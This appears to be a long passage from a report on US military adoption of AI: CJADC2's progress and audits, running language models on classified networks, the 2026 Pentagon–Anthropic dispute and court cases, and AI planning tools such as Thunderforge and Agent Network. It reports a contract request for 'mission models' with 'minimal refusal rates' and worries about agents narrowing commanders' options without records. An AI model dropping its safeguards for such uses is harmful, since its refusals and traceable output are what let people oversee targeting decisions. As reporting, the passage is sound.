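In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said CJADC2 had reached "minimum viable capability", according to GovConWire's *3 Progress Areas as DOD’s CJADC2 Enters 2025*. The phrase resembles the software term "minimum viable product", the smallest version of a product useful enough to release and improve. An official later credited the 2023 experiments with preparing the way for this capability, and Nextgov's *DOD’s emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024) describes it as an initial version of the effort to streamline communication between combatant commands.

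The department declined to say what the capability consisted of. Albon (2024) reports in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a Palantir executive would not confirm that MSS was part of it, although the experiments had used MSS.

The public record supports only "announced" on the six-stage scale. Hicks presumably meant more, since a delivered capability should be accessible to at least some staff. This is plausible, because the experiments ran on operational networks, where software needs accreditation. But without a list of the capability's parts, outsiders cannot check which commands had it or what they did with it. If MSS was its core, few people could have been using it for this purpose, because Palantir was still testing the prototype with a limited number of operators when it won the production contract that May.

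### What the auditors found

GAO worked on its review from December 2022 to April 2025 and interviewed officials at all eleven combatant commands. It concluded that the department had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or track progress towards its goals. The coordinating team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and several technical guides since 2020, but Air Force officials and some at the commands said these documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2, and some, including Indo-Pacific Command, asked for guidance on what to do first. The department had requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal 2025.

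Without that guidance, the commands and services built their own systems. GAO lists separate data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands, as well as large programmes in the Army, Navy and Air Force. A command has good reason to buy what it needs now, and some variety is useful in experiments. But GAO found that the teams running GIDE and similar experiments often recorded lessons but did not share them widely, so another command might spend months on a problem that somebody had already solved.

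Some of the obstacles come from document markings and international agreements more than from software. Officials may mark a document as off limits to all foreigners, and the marking is hard to change later even when sharing the document would serve the United States. If Australia and Japan each have an agreement to share data with Washington but none with each other, they cannot join the same data-sharing network. The CJADC2 team told GAO that such problems were beyond its authority, and the people GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on several of them.

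Officials from several organisations also worried about depending on one supplier, because the CDAO was using one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO does not name the contractor. In 2023, MeriTalk reported that the stated aim was a unified data layer not tied to any vendor. By 2025 the CDAO had new leadership and told GAO that there would be no single department-wide data layer. The 2026 decision to build CJADC2 around MSS makes the concern about relying on one supplier more pressing, although the department also plans to pay other companies to write applications for the platform.

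The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to share lessons and to deal with the main obstacles. It only partly agreed that it needed a new framework, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would give the Secretary the necessary information. GAO replied that this could work, but the department had not yet fully applied the process to CJADC2. GAO lists all three recommendations as open, meaning it has not confirmed that the department carried them out.

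Later reviews have each covered only part of the plan. In July 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general evaluated one of its five lines of effort, information sharing with allies. The public summary, DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), gives the objective but no findings. In 2026 GAO examined the Army's contribution to the plan, a new battlefield network. It recommended a detailed schedule for equipping units and an estimate of the full cost, and the department agreed, according to DefenseScoop.

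### Money and silence in 2026

For fiscal 2027, the department asked Congress to raise the budget line that pays for MSS licences, engineering and cloud computing from about $240 million to more than $2 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). Officials wrote that the money would take the department beyond "fragmented deployments", a problem similar to what GAO had criticised a year earlier.

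ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads the $2.3 billion requested for MSS and the Joint Fires Network over five years. That is hard to reconcile with DefenseScoop's figures, since the department plans to request more than $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031 for the main budget line alone.

The money for wider access to MSS comes under the Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative. The published documents mostly describe what the department will buy, rather than changes in how headquarters work. A further $60 million would go to a Virtual Joint Operations Center, a command centre that runs in a web browser for units with poor connections. When DefenseScoop asked about the two initiatives in May, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to say more.

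The department may also give CJADC2 its own organisation. In his March memo on MSS, Feinberg told the research and engineering office to consider "a potential CJADC2 Program Office" as the permanent home for MSS. Defence leaders also floated an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine MSS with the CDAO's Edge Data Mesh in a new platform and program of record, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Anonymous sources said that Colonel Solsbury, the new MSS director, was leading related work. If the office opens, CJADC2 will have a formal programme, after years in which officials said it was not one.

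Stanley's testimony in May contains the most specific official claims about progress. He said European Command and his office had developed MSS into a system to replace the command's older shared map, and he called it "the gold standard" for work across directorates. He also said MSS provided a single view for decision-makers from the forward operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. This could mean that the President uses MSS himself, that an aide shows him its map, or that his briefers draw on it. Stanley did not specify which, and he was asking Congress for money at the time.

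In the summer DefenseScoop asked how far the commands had come with CJADC2 and whether all of them could use the latest technology through MSS. A Pentagon official answered neither question directly and instead listed the programmes through which the CDAO supports the commands. Secrecy may partly explain this, since GAO mentions in a footnote that other successes from the experiments are classified.

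## Language models on classified US networks

The Maven Smart System can summarise secret reports or suggest next steps only if a language model runs on the same classified network as the data. At first that model was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude in a dispute over what a supplier may forbid a military customer to do, and had to replace it with other companies' models while US forces were fighting in Iran.

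### Getting a model onto a closed network

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them on specialised chips. Ordinary users send questions over the internet to a company's data centre, where the model runs and sends back answers. An officer cannot send a secret plan over the internet, so the model has to run on the classified network where the plan is stored.

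A language model on a classified US network first needs an isolated cloud, a set of computers with no connection to the public internet. Engineers bring in the model's weights through a controlled transfer. Security officials then examine who can log in, what the software records and where its output goes, and decide whether to accredit it. A company can save time by putting its model inside a platform that officials have already approved, but the model still needs its own review. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (March 2026), Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, called software changes in the department "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months."

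The people who maintain the model need security clearances. If a model gives a bad answer about a secret document, an engineer without a clearance is not allowed to see the question, the document or the answer. A company that wants to support users properly has to have cleared staff working on the classified network.

Updates are slower too. A company can fix a fault and give every user on the public internet the new version the same day, but somebody has to carry that version across to a closed network and test it there, so an officer may have an older model at work than on his phone. Because the network is isolated, the supplier cannot switch the model off or change it remotely, and it cannot see what users ask.

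Classified networks also have limited computing power. A commercial cloud can shift idle chips between customers, but a classified cloud can use only the chips installed in it. It needs enough of them for a crisis, when every staff section has questions at once. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. He was talking about the department and the industry as a whole. The shortage is probably worse on classified networks because they cannot use spare chips from elsewhere.

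A company can sign an agreement before anyone has done this work, so the signature alone puts no model on an officer's screen.

### Claude's head start and the four contracts of 2025

Claude reached classified networks in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, whose platform already ran on them. According to Scientific American, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, and until early 2026 Claude was the only language model publicly known to be operating on those networks. Kahn said that Claude ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and worked more like a chatbot than an agent. In Kahn's account, it turned masses of unstructured information into readable intelligence and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

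On 14 July 2025, CDAO announced contracts of up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows". The office was already giving the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office general access to language models through an Army service, and it listed MSS among the platforms with models built in.

The announcement gave little detail about the terms. More came out in September 2026, when The Intercept, a US news outlet, obtained over 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The companies could receive test data, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's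 plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on those plans, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the forecasting. She told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses the dangers of its own product for its customer, and that she would rather rely on independent assessment. The companies know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, so the Pentagon has a reason to ask them. The papers do not show whether it also asked independent assessors.

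The four contracts had little visible effect on classified networks for months. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil for unclassified work in December 2025, Anthropic was still the only one of its original AI partners whose models were also part of classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions. An appeals court later described them as bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The first ban covers weapons that choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. It would not prevent an analyst from using a model to sort reports about a target.

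In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology the next day, about an hour before the deadline, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label typically used for foreign adversaries, according to DefenseScoop. He also wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic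 Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks the same day.

Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

In a statement in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability and so putting troops at risk. On this view, Congress, the courts and elected leaders set the limits on what the military may do, and a software company has no standing to add more. The case also has a practical side, because commanders need to know before an operation that a tool will work, and they can't be sure of that if the company and the government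 might read a clause differently.

Amodei replied that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", meaning that Anthropic was refusing two kinds of work but claimed no say over particular missions. He also said he wanted a smooth handover if the talks failed, so that forces would not lose important tools during major combat.

The two positions differ only over lawful uses that Anthropic would still forbid. Fully autonomous weapons are one example, since US law does not ban them. But if Kahn's description of Claude in March is right, neither prohibition applied to what Claude was doing on classified networks at the time, and the argument was mainly about who would decide on later uses. DefenseScoop, however, mentions reports that the tension arose from disagreements over how the military was using Claude in certain operations.

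Anthropic would have found it hard to enforce its terms in any case. On a closed network, a supplier can limit use only through the contract and the refusals it trains into the model before delivery. It cannot monitor compliance with the contract unless the customer allows it. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in one strike in the Iran war, he said he did not know.

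### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each, as explained in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects to the outcome of the second case.

The first case, over a defence procurement law, went to Judge Rita Lin in California. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had penalized it without first giving it the process the Fifth Amendment requires, according to a CNN report quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. The Pentagon may still decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude unsuitable and buy another model,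 as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Under her ruling, it may not punish the company beyond that contract.

Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority concluded that the department had enough evidence to doubt that the military could depend on Claude, given the limits built into the model and the open dispute over its contract, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

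Much of the second case concerned the meaning of a few verbs. The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody might "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation. Anthropic argued that this definition describes hostile states and other bad actors, and does not cover openly stated contract terms. The majority read "manipulate" as meaning only to arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" as meaning only to decline to allow. In its view, Anthropic's conduct mattered regardless of its motives.

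Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She also noted that under the broader definition, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms that the department finds unreasonable. That applies to every company that sells the Pentagon a model with conditions attached, and it weakens their position in later negotiations.

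The rulings conflict over free speech, but both can stand for now because each concerns a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favouring the executive. A win for Anthropic would lift the second designation, but it would not put Claude back on a classified network unless the Pentagon wanted it there.

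### What OpenAI agreed to

The papers that The Intercept obtained include one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's agreement of 27 February. Under it, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help staff install and use its models. The engineers may work at combatant commands and at headquarters in a theatre of war. This partly solves the problem of providing support on a closed network, and puts a supplier's employees close to the staffs that write plans.

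OpenAI has publicly listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It says that the signed agreement contains them. The first two look much like the limits that the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and added protections against surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The Intercept's reading is that the wording still permits anything the government considers lawful. If so, the limits restate the law, and the Pentagon gave up little. Outsiders cannot check, because officials blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested reader.)

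None of the released papers on Google and xAI has an oversight section. Such a section may appear in the companies' agreements on classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting to receive.

The most disputed text is in an amended OpenAI contract labelled P00003. It requires the company to deliver, among other things, "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national-security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The contract does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. The public version of ChatGPT declined The Intercept's request to rank targets for drone strikes, and a model that refuses such requests is useless to a targeting cell. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something narrower, such as a model that answers questions about missiles but still refuses to help build a chemical weapon.

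Both OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase was in the final contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* explains why the outlet doubted the denials. It had requested only executed contracts, and no page is marked as a draft. Both parties had also signed a separate document on 6 February that refers to P00003 by name. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the text was the signed version, but hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, told it to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and promised the correct one without giving a date.

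OpenAI says the department proposed the wording in an earlier draft and OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if both sides had signed the phrase on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later, but OpenAI says it never agreed to such language. The agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading about mission models, but its text is entirely blacked out.

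The Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses requests, as OpenAI itself confirms. It is unclear whether OpenAI promised to provide one, but checking the signed document would resolve this.

### Moving off Claude

Accounts differ on how hard it is to replace one model with another. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, had said that he could not easily replace the existing model. They were probably describing different parts of the job. Once a new model is installed and approved on a platform like MSS, engineers can quickly direct questions to it. However, the model must first pass security reviews, and after the switch staff have to rework whatever they had built around the way Claude responds.

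Kahn worried most about the users. People who have worked with a model for months know which of its answers need a second look. Suppose an analyst always checks the dates in long summaries because her model tends to drop them. Its replacement gets the dates right but sometimes merges two officers with similar names. For a while she will keep checking the dates instead of the names.

On 17 March, Stanley said that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

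On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain what the 90 percent measured, which could be systems, users or the volume of questions. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him saying that everything in MSS had moved "months ago". The March order's 180-day deadline had passed on 2 September, so the department was slightly late unless officials had granted exceptions.

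The Pentagon then seems to have finished replacing Anthropic's tools. In early October the BBC reported that it had stopped using them, in an article Prensa Libre ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A few days later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said of Claude, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the platform in question, so Sankar has a commercial interest in saying the change went smoothly. The department has not published a list of the systems it moved.

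Michael said that MSS users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". He gave no test results. Part of the preference may come from comparing a new model with an old one, because the closed network may have stopped receiving new versions of Claude once the dispute began.

Claude's withdrawal is a poor test of how much those staffs relied on language models, because Claude stayed in place until its replacements were ready. It shows that the Pentagon could do without Claude, given half a year, but not whether the staffs could still do their work on time without any language model. The Pentagon kept Claude running during a war after calling it a security risk, which suggests that at least some staffs would have struggled. Michael said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake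 whatever one thought of the dispute.

### Which models run where

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, which now owns xAI, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the press release, the companies "will provide resources to deploy" at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7. The Pentagon did not respond when DefenseScoop asked which of the eight already had authorisation. Some of the companies mainly supply the cloud that models run on, so the agreements do not necessarily bring eight new models.

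| Company | Public evidence about classified networks | Stage it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Claude) | On classified networks from late 2024 and in MSS; the BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using it | Used, then withdrawn |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Michael describes MSS users' reactions to it | Used in MSS |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Michael describes MSS users' reactions to it | Used in MSS |
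| Google (Gemini) | May agreement; under test in June, according to Tech Times | Contracted |
| NVIDIA and Reflection | May agreement | Contracted |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | May agreement, at least partly for infrastructure | Contracted |

ChatGPT and Grok almost certainly run at secret level. Michael did not state the level, but he mentioned them while discussing the move on classified systems, and MSS is widely used on the secret network. No official has publicly named a model that military staffs use at top secret level. MSS reportedly has a top secret version, which may well include a language model, but that is a guess.

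Most staff outside MSS are still waiting for language models on classified networks. On 22 September, almost five months after the eight agreements, Michael's deputy, James Mazol, told a conference that the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, the most tightly restricted projects.

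## AI planning assistants at the combatant commands

Once a language model runs on a secret network, a command can use it to help choose what to strike or to help plan operations. Planning support affects which courses of action the commander sees, and so what the command tries to do in the first place. An analyst can often catch a targeting tool's wrong label by looking at the image, but if a planning tool leaves out a workable option, the commander has no record of it to check.

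Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software that could help a four-star commander plan by pointing out unusual behaviour by an adversary, assessing the risk, and suggesting ways to reduce it or deter the adversary. In July 2026 they left decisions at that level to a later paper. The Pentagon had started building such a tool more than a year earlier.

### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, hired Scale AI to lead work on a prototype planning assistant called Thunderforge. Scale is a San Francisco company that prepares data for AI models and builds software that uses them. Its main partners are Microsoft, which supplies language models, and Anduril, a weapons and software company whose Lattice system combines data from drones and other sensors. According to Scale AI, Anduril was connecting Scale's language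 model to Lattice's simulation software. DIU did not disclose the contract's value (Defense One, 2025).

The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would direct a war with China or Russia. DIU listed three tasks for the software: developing campaigns, which means arranging many operations over weeks or months; allocating resources across a whole theatre, such as deciding which bases get scarce interceptor missiles; and strategic assessment, or judging how the overall situation is changing.

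DIU's earlier request to industry was more specific, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. DIU wanted software that would summarise large volumes of information, find patterns in it, and draft operations plans and orders. The software should also wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. These tasks cover nearly every step of the planning process except the commander's choice of a course of action.

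Much of the appeal of these tools is that they could take over tedious work. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes staff officers spending hundreds of hours collecting unit readiness reports, transport timetables and bridge load limits from incompatible computer systems. A tool that did only this would give planners more time to think. Thunderforge was also supposed to handle information at several classification levels, which it would need to do to be of much use for real war plans.

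Evidence that the commands have received working software comes mainly from Scale AI. In autumn 2026 the company advertised an eBook for command staffs, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, with "real-world results" from Thunderforge at both commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about the eBook, describes agents as already speeding up planning and simulation at the commands. According to the summary, agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that used to take specialist programmers weeks.

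The 36 percent in the eBook's title is less impressive than it looks. The advertisement applies it to "strategic and operational planning time", but *Media Monitor* applies it only to mission analysis, an early step of the process. If a staff spends five days of a twenty-day planning effort on mission analysis, saving 36 percent of that time shortens the whole effort by less than two days, or 9 percent. The figure reportedly comes from independent tests with control groups, a good design, in which the teams using AI did work of equal or better quality. But neither the advertisement nor the summary names the organisation that ran the tests, gives the number of teams, or specifies that they used Thunderforge.

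Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described AI projects at both commands in his May 2026 testimony but did not mention Thunderforge. The omission is only a weak sign of trouble, because DIU, not his office, runs the project. Thunderforge has certainly reached the contracted stage on the six-stage scale. Some planners have also used it, at least in trials, if Scale's "real-world results" means what it appears to mean. DIU said it would extend the software to the other commands if it met expectations, so a decision to extend it would be much better evidence that it had than the eBook is.

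### What Scale's $500 million covers

In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract for help sifting data and making decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale's own account does not support reading the contract as an expansion of Thunderforge.

The CDAO raised the ceiling of its September 2025 agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million (Harris, 2026, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*). Actual spending may be much lower. Any part of the department can start a project with Scale by sending money to a central contracting office, without a new competition.

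Under the agreement, Scale sells software and labelled data for training computer-vision models, a platform on which government staff can build and test their own language-model tools, and short engineering projects. It also sells Donovan, an assistant that helps intelligence and operations staff find answers in large collections of documents. Donovan is the closest of these to planning support. Harris lists customers in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, defense agencies and the Secretary's offices, but no combatant command, and she does not mention Thunderforge.

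Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public-sector business, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement. So demand for Scale's products was probably real, though some was for labelling images. Harris also writes that all the products are available on the department's unclassified, secret and top secret networks. If so, staff with top secret access could already use language models through Scale's platform, although she does not name the models.

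### The AI Acceleration Strategy and Agent Network

On 12 January 2026 the Department of War released an AI Acceleration Strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader. The department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists the projects, which range from drone swarms to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the six-page strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI.

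The strategy puts pressure on the commands to adopt AI quickly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* reports that each command had thirty days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. A monthly "barrier removal board" can waive non-statutory requirements, and the strategy seeks to remove obstacles in testing, certification and contracting. The institute supports the emphasis on speed but wants continuous evaluation to accompany every waiver.

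Agent Network is the project closest to planning. In January the Department of War described it as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). It officially launched on 25 June, with the Indo-Pacific, European and Southern commands as partners. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies software that coordinates the agents.

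MeriTalk reports that the agents are meant to recommend courses of action and will first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials want units to use agents from a common network instead of each building its own.

The department promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is an important limit on targeting, but it does not cover planning, where an agent can influence a decision without selecting any target. Software has to pick the few reports that need a commander's attention from the thousands that arrive overnight, and then describe his options for responding, which narrows his choice before he makes it.

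Outside experts disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument that Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, made in July 2025. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Sikka argued that the model cannot reliably do a task that requires more computation than that, but may still produce an answer. This limit applies to what the model works out in its own text. An agent can use ordinary scheduling software to work out a shipping schedule, so the argument does not rule out useful planning agents. Staff still have reason to check which figures in a plan came from a calculation and which the model generated without one.

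Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about agents that sound confident and run without records or a person responsible for them. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme said that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

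Agent Network was still partly under development at its launch, since the department promised testing "throughout development and fielding". Based on public evidence, its status is "contracted". The commands also have their own related projects. Stanley testified that his office was funding Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which deals with supply and risk, and developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command. He gave no user numbers or results for either.

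### Project Grant

Project Grant, another of the seven projects, could bear more directly on decisions about war, but the department has disclosed very little about it. In January the department said in a single line that the project would transform deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Stanley testified that Grant and another project would break down barriers between "Title 10 and Title 50 data". Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence. He also said that Indo-Pacific Command was one of Grant's leaders. Neither account names a contractor, a budget or a tool.

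Judging by the wording, "dynamic pressure" might mean sending bombers to the region, watching how the adversary responds, and choosing the next move accordingly. Troops at a permanent base, by contrast, are a static posture, and the United States can only speculate about whether their presence deters an attack. Dynamic pressure would require data on US movements and intelligence on the response, which would explain the interest in joining the two. "Interpretable results" could then mean evidence that a particular move had worked. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a government that does nothing after a bomber flight may never have planned to do anything. What this kind of pressure could do in a crisis depends on details that the department has not published.

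### One plan, from request to order

No public document describes, step by step, how a real plan was made with any of these tools. The following example uses an invented situation and is reconstructed from DIU's request, the companies' announcements and the standard planning steps.

An American ally keeps forty marines on a disputed reef. A neighbouring state's coast guard has started turning back their supply boats, and the marines have food for three weeks. The Secretary of Defense asks Indo-Pacific Command for options.

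During mission analysis, a model goes through several hundred pages of intelligence reports, treaties, weather records and readiness data, then drafts a summary of the facts, assumptions and limits. Staff have to check the important facts against the original documents, starting with the date on which the food runs out. They also have to look for what the summary omits or softens. Suppose the ally's government has written that no US warship may come within twelve miles of the reef unless that government asks. If the model condenses this to "ally prefers a low profile", a planner who reads only the summary will mistake a firm limit for a preference.

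*Developing courses of action.* The model also drafts the options. In one, a US destroyer escorts the supply boats, and in another, aircraft drop food by parachute. In a third, the ally sends a civilian ship with journalists on board while US aircraft watch from a distance. Planners can get twelve options within a minute, but eight may be the same escort plan with different ships. The staff must check that the options really differ, that the command can supply them and that they are lawful. They must also look for missing options, which is easier if they listed their own before reading the model's.

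*Wargaming.* Software runs the simulated opponent. The Thunderforge announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, said agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". In this case, one agent plays the coast guard's commander and another the US force. Simulation software calculates where the ships can go, how long they take and how much fuel they use. The destroyer approaches, the coast guard blocks it with unarmed vessels, and the US side has to respond.

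The staff can repeat this simulation a hundred times overnight, which could be a large improvement in a crisis, when they might otherwise have time only for a conversation. If the ships collide in seventy of the runs, that shows how the model behaves with those instructions, not that a real collision is 70 percent likely. Intelligence officers have to judge whether the real coast guard would behave the same way.

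The Air Force has run into the same problem in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, as saying that the tools it uses to explore its own courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy side. Niewood warned that adversaries "may think differently than we do". If the same model writes the plan and the opponent's replies, a mistaken assumption about the opponent may affect both and would then go undetected in the wargame. China is an especially hard case because, as Losey notes, it has not recently fought a major regional war for the United States to observe.

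The model scores each option in a table for speed, cost and risk of a wider war. The staff check the scores, and the commander decides how much each criterion matters. The escort ranks first if speed matters most, and the parachute drop does if avoiding a clash matters most. Once the commander has chosen an option and senior leaders have approved it, the model drafts the order. Staff have to check all the times, places and units in the order because other people will act on them.

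### What the Air Force experiments measured

The most detailed public figures on AI-written courses of action come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week trials in Las Vegas, software developers work beside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The problems are much smaller than a campaign. A course of action might combine aircraft, weapons, jammers and tankers to deal with one threat, and participants have minutes to produce it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a tool like Thunderforge.

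The first round, in April 2025, brought together US and Canadian operators. An Air Force colonel said it showed that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

In the second round, in July 2025, six company teams and one military team built software to choose the best available weapon for a given target. The organisers compared crews with and without the software. The third round, in September, had the same mix of teams, plus British operators. The problems were broader, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a Navy ship that had lost power.

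| | July 2025, official account | July 2025, Maj. Gen. Claude | September 2025, official account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time with software | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time without it | Not stated | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as human-only teams | 10, against 3 from people | More than people produced |
| Quality | On par with people | "Weren't necessarily completely viable" | Best tool 97 percent workable, people 48 percent |

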